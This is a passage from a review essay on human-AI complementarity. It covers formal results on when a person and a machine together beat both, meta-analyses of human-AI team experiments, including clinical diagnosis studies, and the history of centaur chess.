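| Second example, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second example, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Second example, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The left side of the condition is 0.125 in both examples. The covariance is 0.1 in the first, which is too small, and 0.175 in the second, which is large enough. The team can beat both members even when the person and the machine find the same type harder. If the person's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the machine's are 0.53 and 0.47, the gaps between them are the same as in the second example and the team's average loss is again 0.45.

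Under these assumptions, a team that beats both of its members on average cannot also beat the person on every type of case. If it did, the machine would have to be better than the person on every type, and then the team could not beat the machine. In the second example, the loss on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the person starts using the machine. If the types correspond to groups of patients, one group gets worse diagnoses while the average improves.

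The assumption that the team's loss lies between its members' losses is strong. An average of two estimates can be better than both: if the truth is 100, estimates of 90 and 110 are each off by 10, but their average is exact. The result about constant weights therefore applies to averages of losses, not of predictions. The astronomers who averaged volunteers' scores with a neural network's used the same weights for every image, and their average beat both.

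Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a stricter standard that compares the team on each case with whichever member did better on that case. Under this standard, choosing between two members' answers never counts as complementarity, however good the choices are. Two judges who each get 80 of 100 cases right, with independent errors, would together have to get more than 96 right, rather than more than 80.

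Averaging numerical estimates can still meet this standard, as the 90 and 110 example shows. For yes-or-no questions, a pooled probability that lies between the two stated ones cannot, because the stated probability nearer the truth has a loss at least as low. The pooled probability has to fall outside the range of the two. For example, if two independent judges each give a 70% chance of "yes" and both answers were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives 84%. Ferrario recommends the stricter standard where individual errors matter a lot, as in medicine. But it compares the team with a perfect selector that nobody can build, and even a flawless deferral policy would not meet it.

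### What calibrated probabilities cannot guarantee

Donahue and colleagues take the weights as given, but a designer has to choose them, perhaps using the person's and the machine's probability estimates. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that these estimates guarantee little, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

In their setting, two or more agents give calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no question. Alone, each answers "yes" if its probability is above one half. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into a single answer. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. They prove that every reliable strategy must always give the same agent's answer, as long as all the stated probabilities are strictly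 between 0 and 1. (If that agent's probability is exactly one half, the strategy can answer either way, but it must answer the same way each time.)

Averaging can go wrong, as in a small example where a person and a machine judge 12 patients. The person cannot tell group A from group B, and the machine cannot tell group A from group C.

| Group | Patients | Truth | Person's probability of illness | Machine's probability | Average |
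| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | Healthy | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| B | 7 | Ill | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| C | 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The person and the machine are both calibrated. For example, 7 of the 10 patients to whom the person gives a 70% chance of being ill are ill. The person calls everyone ill and is right about 9 of the 12 patients. The machine calls groups A and C healthy and is right about 10. Averaging calls everyone ill, so it is also right about 9. If we add 12 more patients for whom the person and the machine swap roles, each gets 19 of the 24 right, but averaging gets only 18.

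The general proof does this for any rule that doesn't always follow the same agent. Such a rule overrules each agent on at least one combination of probabilities. For each agent, Peng and colleagues construct a setting where overruling that agent is a mistake, and where the rule is less accurate than that agent and no more accurate than any other. Mixing these settings makes the rule less accurate than every agent.

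Later papers have paraphrased this theorem loosely. Campagner and colleagues, for example, describe it as a result about rules that consider only each agent's overall accuracy, but the rules it covers use a separate probability for every case. The theorem shows only that calibration cannot guarantee that averaging will beat both members, or even that it will do no worse than the weaker one. Complementarity is still possible, and averaging may work very well in a particular hospital.

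The missing information is how the two sets of probabilities relate to each other. Someone with records of past patients would see that those who got 70% from one member and 40% from the other were always healthy, and could then classify all 24 correctly. Learning to defer relies on records like these. The theorem also makes an exception for an agent who is completely certain, because a calibrated agent who states 0% or 100% is always right. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one member the main responsibility and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. Their result applies to the number of right answers. If performance is measured by squared error instead, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worse agent.

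*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* covers a situation between complete records and none. A person can compare their own forecasts with an AI's but does not know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. The goal is a rule that is certain to do at least as well as the person alone, and sometimes better, which is augmentation rather than complementarity. With squared error and normally distributed signals, such a rule exists exactly when

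γ < δ × N.

Here δ is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, γ is the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, and N is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. The rule adjusts the person's forecast slightly, using only the part of the AI's forecast that the person's forecast does not predict.

If the errors are negatively correlated, the condition holds for any AI that meets a minimum level of skill. If they are positively correlated, the condition is hardest to meet for accurate people, whose forecasts contain little noise. This difficulty disappears when the AI's quality is known exactly, and any forecast that isn't redundant can then help.

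In practice the errors were positively correlated, at 0.963 on questions about future events and 0.216 on predicting the results of social science experiments. Prompting the model to take a contrarian view lowered the correlations to 0.498 and −0.338. On the social science predictions, where the correlation became negative, the robust rule reduced squared error by about 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt.

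### Who is right when the two disagree

Campagner and colleagues make no assumptions about probabilities or noise. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which a person judges a case, sees the machine's answer and then gives a final answer. If people never change their answer when the machine agrees with them, the team's answer differs from the machine's only when a person disagrees with the machine and keeps their own view. The team beats the machine exactly when people are right more often than wrong in those cases. For complementarity, the team must also beat the person, which happens exactly when people who switch to the machine's answer are right more often than wrong.

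The first of these is the count that Meehl wanted for broken-leg cases.

The table applies this to the seven clinical datasets. Each pair of counts shows how many final answers were right, then how many were wrong. The last column gives the accuracy of the person, the machine and the team.

| Study | Kept own view | Switched to the machine's | Left a shared answer | Person / machine / team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
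| Knee MRI | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | 1 / 11 | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.77 |
| Heart ECG | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 0.59 / 0.70 / 0.66 |
| Spine X-ray | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | 10 / 16 | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.88 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | 4 / 53 | 0.73 / 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | 3 / 10 | 0.78 / 0.81 / 0.80 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | 52 / 15 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.84 |
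| Endoscopy, colorectal | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | 245 / 173 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.80 |

The spine and colorectal studies used real AI tools, and the others used simulated ones. Some printed counts do not match the described design. For example, the knee study lists 1,548 readings, but 12 radiologists each reading 120 scans would give 1,440.

In every study, clinicians who switched to the machine's answer were right more often than wrong. The team outperformed both the clinicians and the machine only in the three studies where clinicians who kept their own answer were also right more often than wrong. Knee radiologists who kept their own answer when the machine disagreed were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so the team did worse than the machine. Colorectal endoscopists who did the same were right 954 times and wrong 251 times.

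Strictly, the theorem does not apply to the colorectal study, because the endoscopists abandoned an answer they shared with the machine 418 times. Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version that adds these cases to both comparisons. The team got (954 − 251) + (245 − 173) = 775 more readings right than the machine, and (827 − 540) + (245 − 173) = 359 more than the endoscopists alone. When clinicians in the spine study abandoned a shared answer, they were wrong more often than right, but their other decisions more than made up for this.

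These theorems follow from counting alone, so they hold for any data and cannot predict which teams will succeed. But they identify two counts that a hospital could monitor once it knows the true diagnoses.

In all four studies without complementarity, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting its mistakes. But these clinicians kept their own view in 68% to 87% of disagreements, which gives little support to the idea that they gave in too easily. They were poor at telling when they were right. The knee radiologists kept their own view 91% of the time when it was right and 84% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 64% and 23% for the colorectal endoscopists.

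Arithmetic also explains part of the pattern. When a person and a more accurate machine disagree, the machine is usually right, so a person who overrules it at random will usually be wrong. The more accurate the machine, the better people must be at spotting its mistakes for the team to beat it.

### When both have seen the same evidence

Poor choices are not the only obstacle, because the machine may have little to add. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate the two problems. For squared error and some other common losses, they show that

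gain over the person alone = value of the machine's new information − loss from misusing it.

The first term is the improvement that a perfect reasoner would get from seeing the machine's answer as well as the person's own evidence. The second is the gap between that reasoner's decisions and people's actual decisions. If the second term is larger than the first, people make worse decisions with the machine than without it.

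Amin and colleagues model the evidence as a pool of clues, and the person and the machine each see some of them. They focus on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the machine's answer as independent of one's own evidence. The radiologists using CheXpert seemed to make this mistake.

Suppose a person estimates a quantity by averaging 16 equally good clues. Each clue has an average squared error of 1,000, which averaging reduces to 62.5. The person already has three-quarters of the machine's clues, but counts them again when using the machine's answer.

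| Machine's clues | Shared with the person | Error of the machine alone | Error of the person using the machine | Error with the best use of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 250.0 | 65.0 | 58.8 |
| 16 | 12 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 15 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 47.6 |

The weakest machine makes the person worse, even though it has one new clue. The middle one produces complementarity. The strongest does slightly better alone than with the person's help. Amin and colleagues prove that this sequence occurs when overlap is intermediate. There is no harmful phase when overlap is low, and no complementary phase when it is high.

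They conclude that the machine will eventually do better alone if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This conclusion depends on the overlap staying roughly constant, which they justify by assuming that better machines draw more clues at random from the same pool. A machine with a new kind of sensor could reduce the overlap. In the last column of the table, a person who knows exactly which clues are shared still adds something to the strongest machine.

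That last point conflicts with the limit that Guo and colleagues proposed in May 2026. In their model, the person and the machine each receive a noisy, normally distributed signal, and the confidence of each reflects the signal's strength. Guo and colleagues state that once the correlation between errors reaches a threshold, no rule based on the two answers and confidences can achieve complementarity. For two equally accurate judges, they put the threshold at roughly the judges' accuracy, or about 0.8 for judges who are right 80% of the time.

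The derivation is meant for judges who do only slightly better than guessing. For equal judges with accuracy a, the fuller formula gives a²/(1 − a), which equals a only when a is 0.5. At 80% accuracy it gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

For equally good judges, the model itself also seems to have no such threshold, at least if the two signals are jointly normal. Adding their signals cancels some of the noise unless the signals are perfectly correlated, so the sum is a better guide than either one. But the gain can be tiny. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time could reach about 88% together if their signals are independent, but only about 80.1% if their signals have a correlation of 0.98, which makes the correlation between their errors about 0.86.

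Guo and colleagues tested the threshold on 4,000 pairings of people and classifiers labelling distorted photographs. Pairs below it gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was not clearly different from zero. The results are at least as consistent with a gain that fades gradually as with one that stops at a threshold. The researchers also conclude that a team gains more when one member's confidence is a much better guide to whether they are right than the other's. Such a difference may help, but it isn't necessary for a gain, since the two independent judges who reach 88% are equally good in every respect.

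### Where useful differences come from

If overlap limits what a team can gain, designers need to know what makes a person and a machine differ. Hemmer and colleagues (2025), as described by Ferrario and colleagues, identify two sources of difference. One is unequal information, as when a doctor has talked to the patient and the machine has only the medical record. The other is unequal capabilities, as when both see the same scan but extract different things from it. Ferrario and colleagues object that this account is very general and doesn't explain how a team should reconcile its members' answers.

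Separate pieces of information can be far more useful together than alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI use independent evidence, and each detects 70% of cases and raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and reports the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both report it, the chance is 83%. If treatment is justified only when the chance is above 50%, reports from both would justify treating the patient, but a report from the doctor or the AI alone would not.

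Accuracy alone does not show whether people have such information. A doctor may be less accurate than a model overall and still have important information that the model lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) developed a method to look for it, which Peng and colleagues describe as finding groups of cases that one agent cannot tell apart, then using the other agent's predictions to separate them.

Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 35% chance of being ill because they look identical in its data. A doctor thinks 100 of them are ill, and 60 of those are, compared with 10 of the other 100. The doctor must be using information the model lacks. The model would call all 200 healthy and be right about 130, while relying on the doctor for these patients would give the right answer for 150. If 35 patients in each group of 100 had been ill, the doctor's opinion would have added nothing. To check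 whether a difference is due to luck, one could shuffle the doctor's answers among the 200 patients many times and see how often a difference as large appears.

This method avoids the problem in Peng and colleagues' theorem because it learns from outcomes how the two sets of predictions are related. It therefore needs many cases with known answers, which can be scarce in medicine. Even when a doctor knows something the machine doesn't, the doctor may not use that knowledge well when deciding with the machine's advice. The knee radiologists were slightly more likely to keep their own answer against the machine's advice when they were right, but not by enough to beat the machine.

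### Is complementarity the right goal?

Ferrario and colleagues object that complementarity can be measured only afterwards and does not account for cost, but they argue that it is still useful as evidence. They draw on computational reliabilism, the philosophical theory that someone is justified in accepting a computer's output if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process is one that usually gives adequate results for the task.

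Ferrario and colleagues apply this to the whole process by which a person and a machine reach an answer. A patient cannot know whether the team got today's diagnosis right when either member alone would have got it wrong. But if the team has repeatedly beaten both members, the patient has some reason to accept its diagnosis.

They treat complementarity as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a machine never makes mistakes, no team can beat it, but a person who always follows it is perfectly reliable. Two very poor judges can do better together than either does alone and still be unreliable. Other evidence therefore matters, such as whether the developers tested the system on suitable cases, whether its users are trained, and whether anyone checks its performance after updates.

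To account for cost, they define

net gain = (loss of the better member − loss of the team) − λ × cost,

where λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept for each extra unit of effort. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists' error rate fell by about 3.4 percentage points when they used the tool. If this had taken two extra minutes per case, it would have been worthwhile for a hospital that demands one point per minute, but not for one that demands two.

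Ferrario and colleagues also imagine a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of a speaker-recognition tool. The two nearly always agree, so combining their judgements adds little accuracy, while every extra round of checking takes time and must be defensible in court. The researchers think such a laboratory should welcome complementarity when it takes little extra work but should not aim for it.

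This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A good record is weaker evidence after the machine is updated or the kinds of cases change. The formula also doesn't specify which human effort to count against the combination. If the person is the better member, only the extra time needed to use the machine counts. If the machine is better, everything the person does counts, because the machine alone would take no human time.

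The objection applies less to the policies that Horvitz and colleagues computed. The telephone transfer rule and CrowdSynth both used past cases to estimate how much a person's help would add to the current one, and compared that with the cost of the help before anyone knew the outcome.

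## What the experiments show when pooled (2024–2026)

Mathematics can show when a team could beat both of its members, but we need experiments to find out how often teams do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results published between January 2020 and June 2023. Screening 5,126 papers yielded 106 experiments, from 74 papers, that measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several arrangements or used several measures, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

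### Measuring the gain

The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g:

g = (team's average score − comparison score) / standard deviation of scores,

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the team was 2.3 points less accurate. If the scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same g means a gap of just over 1 point.

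The main comparison is between the human-machine team and its better member, which is the machine or the average person, whichever scored higher in that experiment. A positive g in this comparison means complementarity.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team against people alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the machine alone | 370 | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
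| Team against the better member | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – people better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, the experiments show augmentation without complementarity. Teams can beat people on average, and perhaps machines too, and still lose to the better of the two. Suppose a person scores 60 and a machine 80 in one experiment, the person scores 80 and the machine 60 in another, and the team scores 75 in both. The team's average is 75, while the person and the machine each average 70, but the team lost to the better member both times.

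Complementarity was not rare, even though the average effect was negative. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the team beat both the person and the machine working alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy.

### The stronger member matters most

Teams usually achieved complementarity when people alone did better than the machine, but usually not when the machine did better. The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which kind of experiment researchers chose to run. The machine alone did better in about two-thirds of the comparisons, and an even split would have raised the average to roughly −0.04.

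Whether people or the machine performed better alone may also explain part of the difference between decision and creation tasks. In decision tasks, participants choose from a set of options or give a number, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The difference was statistically significant, although the gain on creation tasks was not significant by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often combine work that needs human insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in well. But on creation tasks, teams beat the machine alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52. People were therefore probably better than the machine in most of these experiments, which would favour complementarity whatever the task.

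Results also seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues see as a possible sign of progress. However, teams' advantage over the machine alone rose from −0.21 to +0.67 over the same period, while their advantage over people alone rose only from 0.64 to 0.81. The later experiments may simply have used machines that were weaker relative to their participants.

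### Are better people better at choosing?

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people do well with weaker machines because people who are better than the machine overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. As an example, they cite two tests, on hotel reviews and bird photographs, from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, which also includes a third, on satellite images.

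| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change |

The details of these experiments fit the explanation less well than the first two rows suggest. The machine's answers were simulated. In every task, 22 of its 30 answers were correct, though participants read that it was 90% accurate, and seven of its eight mistakes fell on two kinds of item. With birds, for example, it often confused two species of woodpecker. Some participants saw only the machine's answers, while others also saw a note on the difficult items saying how often the machine was right about them. The reported differences imply that the team scores of 69% and 90% come from the people who saw these notes. Those who saw only the answers did not do significantly better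 than people alone on either task.

In the woodpecker task, people who saw only the machine's answers did worse than people working without it. They came from a group that could usually tell the birds apart unaided. Although they were better at this than the machine, they did not know when to distrust it and followed its mistakes. Similarly, people in the satellite task were far better than the machine and gained nothing from its help, although they had little room to improve.

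People judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake could have done much better without any skill at spotting fakes. According to the notes, the machine was right about only 40% of one kind of review and 20% of another. Anyone who reversed its answers on those two kinds and accepted its answers on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%.

A simpler account also fits the pooled results. Suppose people keep their own answer in 70% of disagreements, and their skill at choosing when to do so adds 5 points to the accuracy they would get by choosing at random. The team's accuracy is then

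0.7 × person's accuracy + 0.3 × machine's accuracy + 5 points.

A person who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 70% of the time get 82% together, which beats both. If the person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the team gets 78%, which is 8 points better than the person but 2 points worse than the machine. People are equally good at choosing between their own answer and the machine's in both cases, but leaning towards their own lowers the team's accuracy more when the machine is better. In the pooled results, teams also improved more on people alone when the machine was the better member (by 0.74) than when the person was (by 0.40).

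Clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed tended to keep their own view. Average scores do not show whether people who are more skilled at a task are also better at choosing between their own answer and the machine's. To find out, researchers would need to count who was right each time the two disagreed.

### What the average leaves out

Because nearly all of the systems left the final decision to a person, the figure of −0.23 is mostly a measure of how well people use advice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the three experiments that divided the work in advance:

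- Physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
- A model learned to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. It kept the images on which its own confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and people handled the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the model.
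- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but worse than those people wrote unaided (5.8).

Pooling the four effect sizes from these experiments gives a g of +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a fairly serious loss to a large gain. Only the image experiment used a computed policy to assign each case, as the telephone transfer rule and learning to defer do. In that experiment, people and machines together outperformed the better of the two alone by 9 points.

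The meta-analysis also excluded simulations, which leaves out most of the evidence on computed policies. Tests of deferral and merging usually replay answers that people gave earlier, as CrowdSynth's did. We can therefore learn very little from the average about whether computed allocation or merging works. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that decision tasks might go better if the machine did only the parts it is clearly better at.

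### How far the results can be trusted

The average stays negative, between −0.28 and −0.19, when any single effect size, experiment or paper is left out. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals favoured positive results on complementarity. They did find signs of this bias for augmentation, so the estimated gain of 0.64 over people alone may be too high.

However, the average is nearly useless for predicting the result for any particular team. About 74% of the variation between effect sizes comes from real differences between experiments, about 24% from real differences between results from the same experiment, and only about 2% from sampling error. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the size of the average. If they follow a normal distribution, about 42% of them are positive.

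The systems and settings also limit what the average can show. Most of the AI was not generative, some was simulated, and all of the experiments took place in a laboratory or online. The analysis leaves out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone. A single accuracy score can also hide rare but very serious mistakes, so a hospital might reasonably keep using a doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the worst errors.

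### Feedback and explanations

Most participants had little chance to learn when the machine was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how each experiment in the same 74 papers worked. Participants typically came for one session, had no practice, and judged a median of 30 cases. Only 10 studies told participants the correct answer after they made a decision (outcome feedback).

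Berger and colleagues then compared studies with and without feedback. All figures measure the team against the better member.

| Studies | Effect sizes | g | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

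Across all studies, g was 0.34 higher with feedback, but the evidence was weak because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. When the AI explained its answers, g was 0.60 higher with feedback, and the data were 21 times as likely if feedback mattered. When the AI gave no explanations, the data showed no sign that feedback made a difference.

This could explain why the original meta-analysis found that explanations made no difference on average. An explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. If they then learn that the answer was wrong, they may start to recognise the kind of explanation that accompanies mistakes. Berger and colleagues looked at individual trials in three datasets and found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

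None of the ten studies varied whether participants got feedback, so other differences between studies could explain the results. According to the list in the preprint *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), at least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback come from the experiment on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. In that experiment, people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes complementarity easier to achieve. Explanations did no better than showing the AI's confidence alone.

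Berger and colleagues added other features of the studies to the analysis one at a time to check whether they could account for the link, and the direction of the effect never changed. But recording whether the person or the machine did better alone does not capture how close they were. The numbers are also a little uncertain, because Berger and colleagues count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original analysis counted 142.

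The preprint of December 2025 concluded that explanations help only when people get feedback. The published version of September 2026 is more cautious, replacing "only" with "mainly". Both versions call for experiments that give feedback to some participants and withhold it from others.

### The same pattern with generative AI

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using almost entirely different experiments. AI agents did most of the work, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and the system is designed to update itself as new papers appear. By late October it had gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

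The results look much like those of 2024. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and fell short of the better member alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). That shortfall is larger than the 0.23 found in 2024, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Without eight experiments that had unusual results, the shortfall drops to 0.20.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The other 88% could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. Those 54 may also be unusual, since researchers might be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it lags behind the newest models.

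This time, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour had better results, whether the human-AI team was compared with people alone (p = 0.005) or with the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). This is encouraging but weak evidence for complementary computing, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. "Division of labour" here also covers any split of sub-tasks between people and AI, with or without a computed policy.

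Automating the analysis can introduce errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers treat their own checks as a sanity check and say larger independent audits are needed.

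### Who should do what?

If dividing the work helps, designers need a way to decide who does which part. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) propose a framework based on three functions of a team, which are attention, memory and reasoning. For attention, a machine can scan a stream of data without tiring while people judge the ambiguous or unfamiliar cases. For memory, it can retrieve past decisions and their sources, which people then check and put in context. For reasoning, it can point out hidden assumptions and conflicts between goals, but people set the goals and remain accountable for the result. A fourth element, coordination, covers who has the right to decide and when to pass a problem on.

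The framework draws on work from many fields but adds no new data. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. They also cite the 2024 meta-analysis for the claims that teams do best when people actively question the AI's recommendations, and that gains are largest when people and machines make different errors. The meta-analysis measured neither questioning nor the overlap of errors, though the second claim has good theoretical support.

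For loan applications, for example, they suggest that an AI score the risk and human officers decide the borderline cases. This may be sensible for accountability, or because an officer can explain a refusal with some empathy. But it improves accuracy only if officers judge borderline cases better than the AI does, and those cases may be just as hard for them. A learning-to-defer system would instead estimate from past decisions which cases officers judge better, and might send them different applications.

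## What people add when the machine is stronger (from chess to language models)

In the pooled experiments, teams usually did better than both the person and the machine alone only when the machine was the weaker of the two. Machines are improving much faster than people, so a gain measured with one year's machine may disappear within a few years. Chess has the longest record of what happens to a team as its machine becomes stronger than the person.

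### When centaurs beat engines

Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 while world champion, proposed that people play chess with computers instead of against them. In 1998 he and Veselin Topalov each used a chess program during a six-game match in León, Spain, which ended 3–3. Between 2005 and 2008, players in eight online "freestyle" tournaments could use any kind of help. People working with programs, known as centaurs, could face programs playing alone, known as engines.

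Centaurs dominated the first of these tournaments. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, six of the eight quarter-finalists were teams of titled players with computers. Only one engine without human help got that far, and a grandmaster with a lesser machine outclassed it. The winners, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports, were two American amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers and four chess programs. Some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. (A lead of 200 points normally means scoring about 76%.)

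The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later checked the quality of play in all eight tournaments with a newer engine, Stockfish 4. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines from the same years. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. Their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'. Regan attributes this to one group of engine matches, which also allowed more thinking time than the freestyle games.

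The amateurs' victory suggests that centaurs did not win because of the human player's skill at chess. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) studied 112 players in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. A rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points in conventional games and made almost no difference in centaur games. Players still differed in how well they worked with engines, but this skill was unrelated or negatively related to their chess rating.

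The grandmaster Arno Nickel, who organised later tournaments, listed what a good centaur did. It ran several engines and looked harder at positions where they disagreed. It also chose between moves they rated equally, decided how long to spend on each move, and steered the game towards positions the opposing engine was known to play badly.

### How the lead disappeared

By 2013, some players thought that people no longer helped the machine in 90-minute games but still did in games played at a day per move. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had written a book drawing lessons for the job market from centaur chess, reported this view in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013).

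The next year, a tournament with 30 participants tested the claim about faster games. Each had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted the games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the 29 rounds. A draw scores half a point.

| Centaurs' colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
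| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs were ahead, but they had played White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. Had they played each color equally often, their score would have been about 54%, which could well be luck over 96 games. One private engine, running on unusually powerful hardware, had four wins, four losses and 22 draws against them. A centaur team did win the tournament, with 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

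A few months later, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky teamed up with Rybka 3, an engine from 2008, against the much newer Stockfish 5. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (2014), he describes losing the first two games. Stockfish was rated about 240 points above Rybka, which alone would have been expected to score only about 20%, so two losses do not show that Naroditsky added nothing. His notes suggest why he struggled. In the first game, he foresaw an attack that Rybka missed, but he could not stop it. In the second, he grew tired after defending for more than 50 moves and quickly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly preferred.

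In 2017 an engine won a large freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), concluded that the centaur era in chess had "lasted barely a decade". The tournament results are roughly consistent with this for games lasting a few hours.

People went on helping for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by finding moves whose value lay too far ahead for engines to detect. That became much harder when engines began using neural networks. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one win came from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses. In the 34th final,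 which began in December 2024, 54% of the games had ended by August 2026. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) notes that all were draws.

These draws suggest that even the best players, with days to think, can rarely add enough to their engines to beat each other, but they don't show how the same players would do against an engine alone. Chess also has a ceiling that many other tasks lack. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, nobody can improve on an engine that never makes a losing mistake. A diagnostic model, by contrast, leaves room for improvement as long as it gets some diagnoses wrong.

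### Choosing between a human move and an engine's

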